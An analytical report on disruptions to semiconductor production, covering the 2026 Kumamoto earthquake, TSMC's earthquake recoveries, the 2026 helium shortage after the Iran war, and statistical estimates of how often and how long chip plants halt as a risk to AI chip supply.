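Sony's accounts do not show how large the earthquake's effect was. On 31 July the company warned of a negative effect but could not say how large, according to ABC News' *Japan's Sony sees profit grow on demand for games* (2026). Sony's *Q2 FY2026 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026) shows that its chip division's sales for July to September were 37 billion yen lower than a year earlier. A weaker yen added 41 billion to that quarter's sales, so the underlying fall was about 78 billion yen, or 13%. The earthquake could explain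 some of this, but so could weaker orders from phone makers. The division's profit still rose, and in November Sony raised its full-year profit forecast for the division from 420 to 450 billion yen, which would be odd after a severe loss.

Recovery times varied widely between two Renesas plants. The Nishiki factory resumed work on the evening of 29 July and was back at capacity on the morning of 31 July (Renesas' *UPDATE 3*, 2026). The Kawashiri factory restarted on 4 August, a day earlier than planned, and returned to its earlier wafer input on 23 August (Renesas' *Update 5 (FINAL)*, 2026). Kawashiri is much closer than Nishiki to Uki, where the shaking was strongest.

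Distance does not fully explain recovery times, though. Mitsubishi Electric's plants north of Kumamoto city are farther from Uki than Kawashiri is. They began to resume work on 30 July, but the company did not report output close to its earlier level until 26 August, according to its *Impact of the 2026 Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026). The earthquake also closed two factories of Tokyo Electron, which makes machines for fabs. 财联社's *日本熊本地震后 当地半导体厂正陆续恢复生产* (2026) reported that the company planned to reopen them from 3 August.

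The day after the earthquake, an analyst at the research firm CINNO said the industry generally expected inspection and repairs to take three to seven days (王, 2026, *熊本地震致多家半导体工厂停工检修，或推升功率半导体价格预期*). That estimate was about right for restarts but much too short for full recovery at three of the four companies.

### Whether preparation has shortened halts

Chipmakers have spent heavily on protecting fabs since the 1999 Taiwan earthquake, which killed more than 2,400 people. According to Rogelberg, TSMC designed its new main buildings to withstand 25% more seismic force than the law required and anchored its machines. It later added dampers that reduced shaking in its buildings by 15 to 20%, and in 2015 it installed an early-warning system. After the Tainan earthquake of February 2016, it braced its ceilings and fitted stoppers to its wafer storage towers to keep the wafers from sliding out.

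TSMC appears to recover from earthquakes faster than it used to. The fabs in Hsinchu needed weeks in 1999, while in 2024 and 2025 the company had most of its machines running within a day or two. But much of the delay in 1999 came from a regional blackout, which stronger buildings would not have ended.

Earthquakes halted Sony's Kumamoto plant in both 2016 and 2026. In 2016 it stopped after the first shock on 14 April (CDRinfo, 2016), and *Sony To Resume Wafer Processing Operations After Earthquake* (CDRinfo, 2016) put the restart in the week after 13 May. That halt lasted about five weeks, compared with one week in 2026. Preparation may partly explain the shorter halt, but the shaking was also weaker. In 2016 the shaking in Kikuyo reached 6-lower, one step above 5+, and two large earthquakes struck within about a day.

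The improvement at Kawashiri is smaller. The plant restarted after eight days in 2016 and seven in 2026, and returned to full wafer input after 38 and 26 days respectively. Toshiba's plant in Oita, also on Kyushu, needed 23 days to start new wafers and 37 to reach full output after the January 2022 earthquake, according to Toshiba's *Impact of Earthquakes in the Kyushu Area* (2022). Older plants that make car and power chips still seem to lose about a month when a strong earthquake strikes nearby.

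The best evidence that design affects how badly an earthquake disrupts a fab comes from January 2025, when one earthquake struck two TSMC fabs in the same science park in Tainan. Press estimates put the share of damaged machines at 30 to 40% in Fab 18, which is newer and has a high rating for earthquake resistance, and about half in Fab 14. Fab 18 also recovered faster. TSMC says it now builds better anchors and seismic isolation into every new fab. AI chip production benefits most because it takes place in the newest fabs.

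Hardening protects buildings and machines better than it protects wafers. Engineers can restart a machine within hours but may still have to scrap the wafers inside, so a short halt costs more as wafers become more valuable. The 2025 earthquake was much weaker than the one in 2024, but it was closer to the advanced fabs and cost TSMC 77% more.

No leading fab experienced the strongest shaking in any of these events. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto experienced 5+ on Japan's seismic intensity scale, while towns about 30 kilometres away recorded 7. In December 2025 Hsinchu recorded only 4 on Taiwan's similar scale. These events are good evidence that a modern fab can survive moderate shaking and recover within days, but very weak evidence of how one would fare in a large earthquake directly beneath it.

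### How exposed the plants are

Most chipmaking takes place in seismically active areas. In 2010 these areas held almost two thirds of world chip capacity and 90% of the capacity of pure contract chipmakers, gasworld reported from figures by the market researcher IC Insights. An insurer had hired IC Insights to estimate the cost of a long shutdown in Hsinchu. The firm put it at no less than $10 billion in lost electronics sales per month, a figure that would be far too low today.

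Those shares have probably changed less than the industry has. In 2023 Taiwan still held 46% of the world's contract chipmaking capacity and 68% of the capacity for advanced processes, which Asia Business Daily defined as 16 nanometres and below.

However, TSMC has large sites in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, spread over about 200 kilometres, and earthquakes since 2016 have hit them unevenly. Tainan was back to normal a day after the April 2024 earthquake, while some lines elsewhere took longer. In January 2025, Tainan took most of the damage. In December 2025, shaking in the south reached only level 2 or 3, and production there continued.

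This spread helps phone makers and carmakers more than it helps AI companies, because most of the 3- and 5-nanometre lines are in Tainan. A single earthquake there could stop a large part of the world's AI processor production while most of TSMC's other fabs kept running. TSMC makes its 2-nanometre chips in Hsinchu and the southern city of Kaohsiung, so the next generation of processors should depend less on one city.

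A power failure could still stop several sites at once. The 1999 earthquake damaged a key substation in central Taiwan and blacked out the north of the island, including fabs far from the epicentre.

HBM production is less exposed to earthquakes than processor production because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their memory in South Korea, where strong earthquakes are rare. However, Micron has large DRAM plants in Taiwan and Japan. Fires and power cuts also happen in regions with few earthquakes, such as the fire in Wuxi and the power cut in Austin.

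### What disasters did to prices

A large loss of supply should raise prices. After an earthquake in Taiwan, G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights tested this in *The Chip Insider®* by comparing chip prices around earlier disasters. For each disaster, he took the monthly change in prices and subtracted the five-year average change for that calendar month to remove seasonal patterns. In the month of a disaster, prices rose on average 2.2% more than usual. The largest rise was 11%, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. After the 1989 earthquake in California, prices fell by 1%.

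Over the following twelve months the average deviation was 0.6%, and prices varied less than in the year before. Hutcheson suspects that this small rise came from buyers choosing to hold more stock, not from a shortage of chips.

Averages across all chips can hide sharp movements in one product. A 2013 fire at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi removed a large share of DRAM supply when only three big DRAM makers remained, and spot prices rose by more than a fifth within weeks. Spot prices apply only to memory sold for immediate delivery, a small part of the market, so they swing more than the contract prices most buyers pay.

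A disaster's effect on prices is also hard to separate from increases that had already begun. Before the Kumamoto earthquake of 2026, nearly 20 makers of power chips had raised prices twice that year, by 10 to 25%, and delivery times had passed 30 weeks. The CINNO analyst expected the earthquake to push prices higher, but some increase was likely in any case.

TSMC's prices would be a poor gauge of damage to AI supply, because the company agrees them with customers in advance and does not auction wafers. A shortfall would show up first as late deliveries, and prices might barely move even if an accident left AI companies short of processors for months.

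## Shortages and embargoes of chipmaking materials

A fab can also stop because a material it needs doesn't arrive. Chipmaking uses hundreds of gases, chemicals and solids, and for several of them one country or even one factory supplies most of the world. The table lists the ten best-known shocks to these supplies since 1993. "Share hit" is the share of world supply that came from the affected plants or country, and a dash marks a missing figure.

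| Start | Input | Cause | Share hit | Duration | Price | Chip output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 1993 | Epoxy resin for chip packages | Explosion at Sumitomo Chemical, Japan | About 60% | Months | Memory up by half or more on spot markets | None known |
| Mar 2011 | Silicon wafers | Earthquake, Japan | About 25% | One to four months | – | None known |
| Mar 2011 | BT resin for package boards | Earthquake, Japan | About half | About two months | – | None known |
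| Jul 2019 | Hydrogen fluoride, photoresist, polyimide film | Japanese controls on sales to South Korea | 70–90%, for one country's buyers | Weeks at worst; controls lasted until March 2023 | Memory up by a fifth, briefly | None known |
| Feb 2022 | Neon | Russian invasion of Ukraine | About half | Permanent at one of two main plants | Up roughly tenfold on some spot markets | None known |
| Aug 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Chinese export licensing | 98% and about 60% | Two months at worst | Roughly doubled by early 2025 | None known |
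| Sep 2024 | High-purity quartz | Hurricane Helene, United States | 70–90% | Weeks | No visible change | None known |
| Apr 2025 | Rare-earth metals and magnets | Chinese export licensing | About 90% | Two to three months at worst | Dysprosium about tripled in Europe | None known |
| Oct 2025 | Packaging of Nexperia's chips | Chinese export ban | One company | About a month at worst | – | Some, in packaging |
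| Mar 2026 | Helium | Iran war | About 30% | Nine months so far | More than doubled on spot markets | None known |

Half or more of world supply was at risk in seven of the ten cases, yet no fab is known to have cut output because of any of the ten. The 2011 earthquake did stop fabs, but by damaging them directly.

### Shocks before 2026

The shares in the table overstate what buyers lost, especially under export controls. In July 2019, Japan began to require a licence for each sale of certain chipmaking materials to South Korea, and shipments of hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning, stopped for several weeks. Officials then approved some sales. Samsung and SK Hynix also drew on stocks, bought photoresist made in Belgium by a Japanese-owned venture, and switched to South Korean suppliers for much of their hydrogen fluoride. By the time Japan lifted the controls, its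 exporters had probably lost more than the Korean chipmakers.

Chinese exports of gallium and germanium fell to almost nothing in August and September 2023 under new export controls, then resumed under licence. China banned sales of both metals to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban eleven months later. While the ban was in force, some metal still reached American buyers through third countries. AI computing needs only tiny amounts of either metal. Chipmakers use silicon-germanium layers to build 2-nanometre transistors, and the lasers that link servers contain gallium.

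Natural disasters and accidents have cut the output of chipmaking materials, but in the recorded cases supply recovered before stocks ran out. The Sumitomo explosion destroyed a unit that made resin for the black plastic cases around chips. Memory buyers panicked and prices jumped, but resin makers and packaging firms had stocks, and Sumitomo's rivals raised their output. In 2024 flooding closed both mining companies at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, whose quartz goes into the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. One restarted after about two weeks. Crucible makers and wafer makers come between the mines and the chip plants, and each holds its own stock, so a gap of a few weeks was unlikely to reach them.

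Neon is a better test because the loss was large and lasting. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of older lithography machines, which still print most layers on an advanced chip. Two Ukrainian firms, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade supply, and both stopped when Russia invaded in 2022. Ingas has not reopened. Fabs kept running because the industry had found other suppliers and learned to recycle neon after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the price rose several-fold. A shortage of neon and helium in 2022 led South Korea to seek more varied suppliers and domestic production, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

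The two shocks of 2025 hurt carmakers most. China's licensing of rare earths cut its magnet exports by about three quarters at the low point, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. Fabs also rely on rare-earth magnets in the motors of their machines, but they need new magnets for new machines and repairs, which can wait longer than a car assembly line. Nexperia, a Dutch company under Chinese ownership, makes simple chips in Europe and packages about 70% of them in China. After the Dutch government took control of the company's decisions, China blocked exports from the packaging plant, and Nexperia's European side then stopped sending it wafers. Honda cut car production in North America. The Nexperia case is the only one in which chip output clearly fell, and it was caused by a dispute over a company, not a shortage of materials.

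### How the Iran war cut off helium

The helium shock of 2026 is the longest test so far of whether a materials shortage can stop advanced fabs. Helium is inert and conducts heat well, so machines blow it between a wafer and its holder to keep the wafer at an even temperature. Engineers also use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment. No other gas does these jobs at an acceptable cost. Neon could replace helium for cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much, according to the physicist Moses Chan in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

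Most helium comes out of the ground mixed with natural gas. Qatar cools its gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export, and plants can collect the helium left at the end because it stays gaseous at that temperature, so an idle LNG plant produces no helium. Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world total (Aris, 2026, *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*), though other estimates put the share nearer 30%.

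The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 2 March Iranian drones forced Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, to shut down. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports that the complex's operator, QatarEnergy, declared force majeure on 4 March, which released it from its contracts with customers.

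Missiles hit the complex again on 18 March and did lasting damage. According to *Helium under pressure*, published by the Qatar Financial Centre, they cut Qatar's LNG capacity by 17%, possibly for up to five years, and its helium exports by about 310 million cubic feet a year, or 14%. The lost exports equal 4 to 5% of world helium supply. Most of the total helium loss therefore came from plants that still worked but could not ship their gas.

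The closure also trapped the insulated containers used to ship liquid helium, which stays cold in them for only about six weeks. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth said in the Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* that about 200 containers were stuck in the strait when the war began, and that moving and refilling them could take months. He warned that the shortage would be severe and that its main effects had not yet arrived.

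Kornbluth also estimated that other sources could replace only about half of Qatar's output, The National (2026) reports. In that estimate, a new Russian plant in the Amur region could supply 600 to 700 million cubic feet, a German storage site about 300 million, and American caverns some more. Qatar exported about 2,200 million cubic feet a year, based on QFC's figures, so Russia and Germany alone could cover a little over 40%. But the German gas is a one-time supply, and Russia imposed temporary export controls on helium in April to protect its domestic supply, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

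### Taiwan's dependence on Qatar

Taiwan, where most AI processors are made, bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Firstpost puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium far lower, at about 30%, with another 30% coming from the United States.

The higher figure is more credible. Rare gases include neon, krypton and xenon, but helium is the only one Qatar exports in quantity. If 88% of all rare-gas imports were Qatari helium, Qatar's share of the helium alone must have been at least 88%. Firstpost's 30% is also close to Qatar's share of Taiwan's LNG, which QFC puts at about a third, so someone may have confused the two gases.

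In March, Taiwan's economics ministry called the helium supply stable and pointed to the United States and Australia as alternative sources, Taiwan News reported. Australia's only helium plant had stopped production in 2023. The United States had helium to sell, but Taiwan's importers had been buying little of it.

South Korea was less exposed, but it also bought more than half of its helium from Qatar, according to QFC. The South Korean government put helium on a list of 14 chipmaking materials to monitor because of the war, according to Fortune (2026). Asian buyers continued to rely on a single source after the shortages of 2022, and Taiwan's reliance almost doubled in the following years.

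### The switch to American gas

In little more than four months, the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan by mid-July, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Asian buyers were partly returning to an old supplier, since American and Canadian producers supplied 46% of the world's helium in 2025, down from three quarters in 2010.

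China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets the ban as a sign that China did not expect the shortage to end soon. China had also begun to build a reserve. The direct effect on other countries was probably modest, because China imports much of the helium it uses (Li, 2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*) and so has little of its own to withhold. The ban matters more as a precedent. Russia had done the same in April, so within five months of the first attack, two governments outside the war had restricted exports to protect their own users.

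Helium prices rose steeply, but from a level too low to matter much to chipmakers. Firstpost reported that the spot price rose by as much as 40% in one week, and analysts warned that it could reach $2,000 per thousand cubic feet if supply stayed tight. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Most large buyers pay contract prices, which rose later and by less. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas company, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July.

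### The position in December 2026

On 16 June, a source told Reuters that QatarEnergy's undamaged LNG plants could reach full output within a month (*QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). An explosion then interrupted the restart, according to GAPP Oil's *QatarEnergy confirms explosion during Ras Laffan restart*, which adds that the complex had produced no helium since early March. The truce between the United States and Iran broke down on 8 July, and attacks on tankers continued through the autumn. In late September, QatarEnergy extended its force majeure on LNG into November and early December, according to Bloomberg's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026).

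Shipments have since partly recovered. In early November tankers were loading at Ras Laffan at about half the pre-war rate, according to Bloomberg's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026), though the data are uncertain because most of the ships do not transmit their positions. *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (Rahman, 2026) reports a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for the whole of November, which is about half of Ras Laffan's capacity of 6.4 million tonnes a month (77 million a year).

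Helium production may not have recovered as far as LNG production. If it has, about 15% of world helium supply is still missing. But more than 80% of Qatar's helium comes from two dedicated units at Ras Laffan, whose output depends on which LNG lines are running, and its containers need separate ships. On 6 November, Marketplace still described about 30% of world supply as cut off. The true figure is probably between 15% and 30%. QatarEnergy expects to restart the damaged LNG lines by mid-2029 (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*), so a small part of the loss will last for years even if the war ends soon.

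### Whether any fab cut output

No chipmaker is known to have lost a day of output to the helium shortage. The best early evidence to the contrary is a remark on 26 March by an executive of the Swiss firm VAT, who said that tight helium supply was already affecting production at VAT and other companies (Baptista, 2026, *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production*). But VAT makes vacuum valves for chipmaking machines and sells them to equipment makers, so a helium shortage there could delay new machines and slow the growth of capacity without reducing what existing fabs make.

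Chipmakers reported almost no effects. *The Chip Insider®–The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reports no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production ten weeks into the war. In June TSMC still expected no significant impact, and Infineon and STMicroelectronics, two large European chipmakers, reported none. By the end of July chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026).

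Individual plants may still have made small cuts, which chipmakers rarely disclose. The clearest sign of strain at a fab comes from Polar Semiconductor, a small American manufacturer, where one of three helium suppliers has restricted its allocations. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) still reported a supply crisis in October, but Sophia Hayes, a chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November, had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

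Reports that nobody has heard of a fab closing are weak evidence that none did, and company accounts are better evidence. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full in the third quarter and its profit rose by more than two thirds from a year earlier, which would be hard to achieve with machines idle for lack of gas. A large loss of AI chips could not have gone unreported, though a day or two of lost production at an older fab still could have.

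### How long the buffers last

Helium stocks covered the first few months. Samsung and SK Hynix had enough for four to six months, according to suppliers cited by Firstpost, although Hutcheson notes that both companies had reported limited inventory. Even a six-month supply would have run out by early September, so stocks alone cannot explain why both companies were still operating after that.

The time a fab can last depends on the gap between what it needs and what still arrives:

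days until empty = S / (N − D)

Here S is the stock, N is the amount of new gas the fab needs each day after recycling, and D is the amount still delivered each day. If D is at least N, the stock never runs out.

A hypothetical fab uses 100 units of helium a day, recovers 80 and buys the other 20. It holds 1,800 units, or 90 days of purchases, and Qatar supplies 88% of what it buys. The table shows what happens when Qatar stops supplying it.

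| Response | New gas needed per day | Delivered per day | Days until empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.4 | 102 |
| Replace half of the lost deliveries | 20 | 11.2 | 205 |
| Recover 90 units instead of 80 | 10 | 2.4 | 237 |
| Both | 10 | 11.2 | Never |

Using both measures prevents the halt, while using only one delays it. The recovery rates are realistic, since TSMC recycles 80 to 90% of its helium, according to Hutcheson. Raising the rate from 80% to 90% halves a fab's helium purchases. But recycling equipment takes months or longer to install, so a fab that has none when the shortage begins will need enough stock to last until the equipment is running. Samsung already had a recycling system and was extending it.

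Gas companies hold larger reserves than the fabs do. Storage caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year, Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the credit-rating firm Moody's told Petroni and Orru. Since chipmakers use about a quarter of all helium, the caverns must hold at least a quarter of a year's world supply, enough to replace Qatar's lost output for about ten months. Linde, the largest industrial gas company, opened a cavern in Texas last year that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet, well over a year of Qatari exports, though it may not be full. The US government can no longer release helium of its own, because it finished selling its reserve to the company Messer in 2024.

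Chipmakers could also outbid other users for helium, and this buffer does not run down with time. Of every 100 units of helium the world normally produces, Qatar supplies 30 and chipmakers use 25. If Qatar's supply stopped and nothing replaced it, chipmakers could still get their 25 units if other users cut their consumption from 75 units to 45, or by 40%. If other producers replaced half of the loss, the cut would be 20%. Hospitals, laboratories, welders and balloon sellers cannot easily match what a chipmaker will pay, because helium is a trivial part of the price of a finished wafer. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected higher helium costs to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026. Its wafers sell for much less than TSMC's most advanced ones, so the effect on TSMC should be smaller.

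Chipmakers have advantages besides price in a helium shortage. Kornbluth told Fortune that the industry allocates gas by the importance of its use, which gives chipmakers high priority. Long-term contracts also help by giving suppliers a reason to serve their regular customers first.

Substituting a different material is the least helpful response to a shortage. Few materials have a substitute that engineers could adopt within months, because any change to a recipe requires new test wafers, and each round of tests can take a full cycle time. Switching to another supplier of the same gas is much faster, though the fab must still check the gas's purity.

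### When fabs would stop

This reasoning depends on there being buyers outside the chip industry. Chipmakers can get more helium by outbidding balloon sellers, but they only raise the price when they outbid one another. Most chip-grade neon goes to chip companies, which may be why its price rose so much more in 2022 than helium's did in 2026. Photoresist for EUV lithography is an extreme case. Only the chip industry uses it, so fabs cannot take any from other industries, and it keeps for only about half a year, so they cannot build up two years of stock. Japanese companies make nearly all of it.

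An accident at one of those photoresist plants is therefore more worrying than a larger loss of helium. No such accident has happened. Japan's 2019 controls covered EUV photoresist, but Japan approved the first exports within weeks. That episode shows that Korean chipmakers could survive a delay in supply, but not whether they could survive a year without it. Each fab also tunes its recipes to a particular photoresist, so a rival's product would need many months of testing even if the rival had some to spare.

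Deliberate embargoes could be harder to cope with than accidents, because a company whose plant has burned down wants to sell again as soon as it can, while a government may withhold supply for as long as doing so harms its target. Governments have mostly stopped short of that, partly because their own exporters lose sales. China went furthest in October 2025, when it announced rules that would have required case-by-case approval for exports of rare earths used to make advanced processors and memory. It suspended the rules a month later under a trade truce, before they could affect production.

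A second loss of helium supply would also strain the buffers. Asian chipmakers now depend heavily on American helium, and Wang warns that this creates a new concentration of risk. According to Marketplace, Wyoming produces 20% of the world's supply, almost all of it at one ExxonMobil plant. Two of the big storage caverns are at Beaumont, on a hurricane-prone stretch of the Texas coast. In October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers, but new plants will take years to build.

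If that plant failed while Qatar was still at half its normal output, the world would lose about 35% of its helium supply, somewhat more than in March. Much of the stored gas has already been used. Chipmakers could in theory still get all they need, because they use only 25% of normal supply and 65% would remain. In practice, governments would protect hospitals' supply, and a country that produces helium might ban exports, as Russia and China did this year. A US ban would remove the most helium, but the country's reliance on Taiwanese chips gives it a strong reason to keep exporting.

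Every buffer except the gas already at the fab also depends on delivery. In 2026 the war closed a route thousands of kilometres from any leading chip plant, and suppliers could send containers from Texas to Taiwan instead. If ships could not reach Taiwan, money and gas reserves abroad would not help, and its fabs could run only on the gas they had stored or could recycle. They would also need electricity, and Taiwan generates much of its power from imported natural gas, which it can store for only a couple of weeks.

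## How often output stops, and for how long

Accidents have stopped chip plants often enough since 2016 to allow a rough estimate of their frequency. The world has never lost a month of AI chip output, so an estimate for that event has to start from the number of years without one.

### Events per year

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest model assumes that the rate stays constant and that one accident makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of events in a period then follows the Poisson distribution:

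P(k events in t years) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

Here λ is the hazard rate per year, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance of no events is e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt).

The best estimate of λ is the number of events divided by the number of years. The record of halts since 1999 covers 23 plants, but one earthquake in 2016 stopped two of them and another in 2026 stopped five, which leaves 18 separate events. Fifteen of these happened in the 10.9 years since the start of 2016, or 1.4 a year. Counting from 1999 would halve that rate. Chip plants probably had as many accidents before 2016, but trade reporters covered fewer of the small ones.

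| Severity | Events | Period | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plant lost at least a day of output | 15 | 2016–2026 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.3 |
| A plant stayed below full output for 30 days or more | 6 | 2016–2026 | 0.55 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| The world lost a month of AI chip output | 0 | 35 years | 0.014 | 0 to 0.086 |

The first interval runs from 0.8 to 2.3 events a year. If the true rate were 0.8, the chance of 15 or more events would be only 2.5%, and if it were 2.3, the chance of 15 or fewer would be the same. In a given year, the formula and the middle estimates give a 75% chance that some plant loses a day of output and a 42% chance that an interruption of a month or more begins at some plant.

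These intervals account for chance but not for uncertainty about which cases to count, which matters most in the second row. Yokkaichi took about 30 days to recover from its power cut, and the slowest plant in Kumamoto took at most 29 days in 2026. Two other halts lasted an unknown number of weeks. Depending on how one classifies these four cases, the row's count ranges from five to nine.

### The rate of an event that has never happened

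No recorded accident has come close to the third row. Yokkaichi made a third of the world's flash memory in 2019, so a complete halt of 30 days would have reduced world output by ten days' worth, and the real loss was smaller. The Wuxi memory plant made a little over a tenth of the world's DRAM in 2013, so a complete halt of four months would have reduced world output by about two weeks' worth.

The 35 years are the period covered by a list of major shocks to the electronics industry. David Byrne, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, compiled the list for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. *Risk in the Electronics Supply Chain from Soup to Nuts* (Byrne, 2024) lists eight shocks between 1989 and 2024, including earthquakes in California, Taiwan and Japan, floods in Thailand and the pandemic. None of them reduced world output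 of advanced chips by as much as a month's production.

The rate is clearly above zero, even though there were no events in 35 years. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 8.6% a year. If the true yearly rate is λ, the chance of 35 years without an event is e^(−35λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/35. A higher rate would make 35 years without an event surprising.

A decision usually needs a best estimate as well as a limit. Bayesian statistics supplies one by starting with a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates before anyone looks at the data, and then adjusting the weights to fit what happened. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson rate gives each value a weight proportional to 1/√λ. After n events in T years the average estimate is

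(n + ½) / T

With no events in 35 years, this gives an average rate of 0.5/35, or 1.4% a year, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below 5.5%. A uniform prior, which weights every rate equally, doubles the average to 2.9% and gives the same upper limit as the rule of three.

When no events have been observed, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) found that priors meant to add no information gave very different results. They recommend using a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new medical dye, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. The old dye had harmed only 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that experience lowers the upper limit to 0.11%.

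They also warn against using an upper limit as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 negative results. Her chance of having the disease was 5.3% using the best estimate of the false alarm rate, but only 1.8% using the upper limit from the rule of three, so the "cautious" figure made the disease look less likely. Similarly, someone who enters the upper limit of 8.6% a year in a forecast of AI progress will overstate the risk to compute and so understate the chance that something else slows AI first.

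Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, also finds no acceptable classical solution for a Poisson count of zero and uses Bayesian methods instead. Atwood (2014), in *Zero-failure data*, writes that engineers whose equipment has never failed can also borrow data from similar equipment, or break the system into parts and estimate each one.

Using data from other fabs gives a much lower rate. Suppose Tainan makes two thirds of the world's AI processors. A complete halt there would have to last 45 days for the world to lose a month of output. In three halts since 2011, a plant has lost at least 45 days of output: the earthquake and the fire at Renesas's Naka factory, and the fire that ended production at Asahi Kasei's plant. If we assume for simplicity that the world had 200 large fabs throughout those 16 years, that is three losses in 3,200 fab-years, or about 0.1% a year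 for a single fab.

Tainan is riskier than an average site because it lies in an earthquake zone and its fabs stand close together. Estimating each cause of a stoppage separately takes this into account. For example, if a violent earthquake struck directly beneath the site once in 200 years, and half of such earthquakes stopped output for at least 45 days, the chance of such a stoppage would be 0.25% a year. Both inputs are invented for illustration. Fires, long blackouts, storms and failures at the few HBM plants would add to the risk.

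A working figure of 1% a year for causes other than war is therefore somewhat high, though it would be hard to rule out anything from 0.2% to 5%. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such loss in a decade is 9.5%.

The same methods apply to shortages of materials. No fab is known to have cut output because of the ten large supply shocks since 1993. Winkler and colleagues give an upper limit of 24% on the chance per trial after ten trials without an event, using a uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Seven of the ten shocks have happened since the start of 2019, about 0.9 a year, so the chance that a shortage stops some fab is about 4% a year. That fab might be a small one with little effect on AI.

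### How long interruptions last

A survival curve shows the share of interruptions that are still going after a given time. Here an interruption ends when the plant returns to full output. Some end dates are missing, which makes the curve harder to estimate. For example, a fire on 20 July 2026 stopped a line at the Italian plant of GlobalWafers, which makes silicon wafers for fabs. Eight weeks later the plant had only partly reopened (Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*). An analyst working that day would have known only that the interruption had lasted at least 56 days.

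When an interruption is known only to have lasted more than 56 days, statisticians call its duration censored. Leaving it out would remove a long interruption from the data, and recording it as 56 days would understate its length. *MARE* (2022), a paper on describing supply-chain disruptions in a form that computers can search, gives examples ranging from a ten-minute fire to a shortage with no defined end.

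The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, includes each censored case until information about it ends. The share of plants still interrupted starts at 100%. On each day that any plants recover, the method multiplies the current share by the fraction of plants still under observation that did not recover that day. On day 18, for example, 12 plants were still under observation and one of them, Sony's, recovered, so the share fell from 71% to 71% × 11/12, or 65%.

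Of the 23 plants, 22 have a usable duration, since the fab with the bad photoresist in 2019 never stopped. Fifteen have a date or forecast for full output. The other seven durations are censored, meaning only a minimum is known, so "weeks" counts as at least 14 days, "months" as at least 60 and "several months" as at least 90. Asahi Kasei's plant never reopened, so it counts as interrupted throughout.

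On this basis, 71% of the plants were still below full output after a week, 48% after 30 days, 20% after 100 days and 10% after a year. Dropping the seven censored cases would lower the share still below full output after 60 days from 30% to 13%.

The curve overstates how long a typical halt lasts, because many short halts never reach the news. It also fits TSMC poorly. In the four TSMC cases with a date or forecast for full output, recovery took two to six days, but in 2016 it took weeks. Most of the long recoveries were at older plants that make car chips, sensors or memory.

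### Tails and time scales

The chance of a very long interruption depends on how quickly the curve falls at its far end, where there is little data. With a thin tail, the share still interrupted halves over every equal stretch of time. With a heavy tail it falls by a fixed proportion each time the duration doubles, so extreme lengths are much more common. One example of each fits the middle of the record:

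- thin (exponential): S(t) = e^(−t/43)
- heavy (power law, from day 30): S(t) = 0.48 × (t/30)^(−0.83)

Here S(t) is the share of plants still below full output after t days.

| Days | Record | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 60 | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 365 | 10% | 0.02% | 6% |

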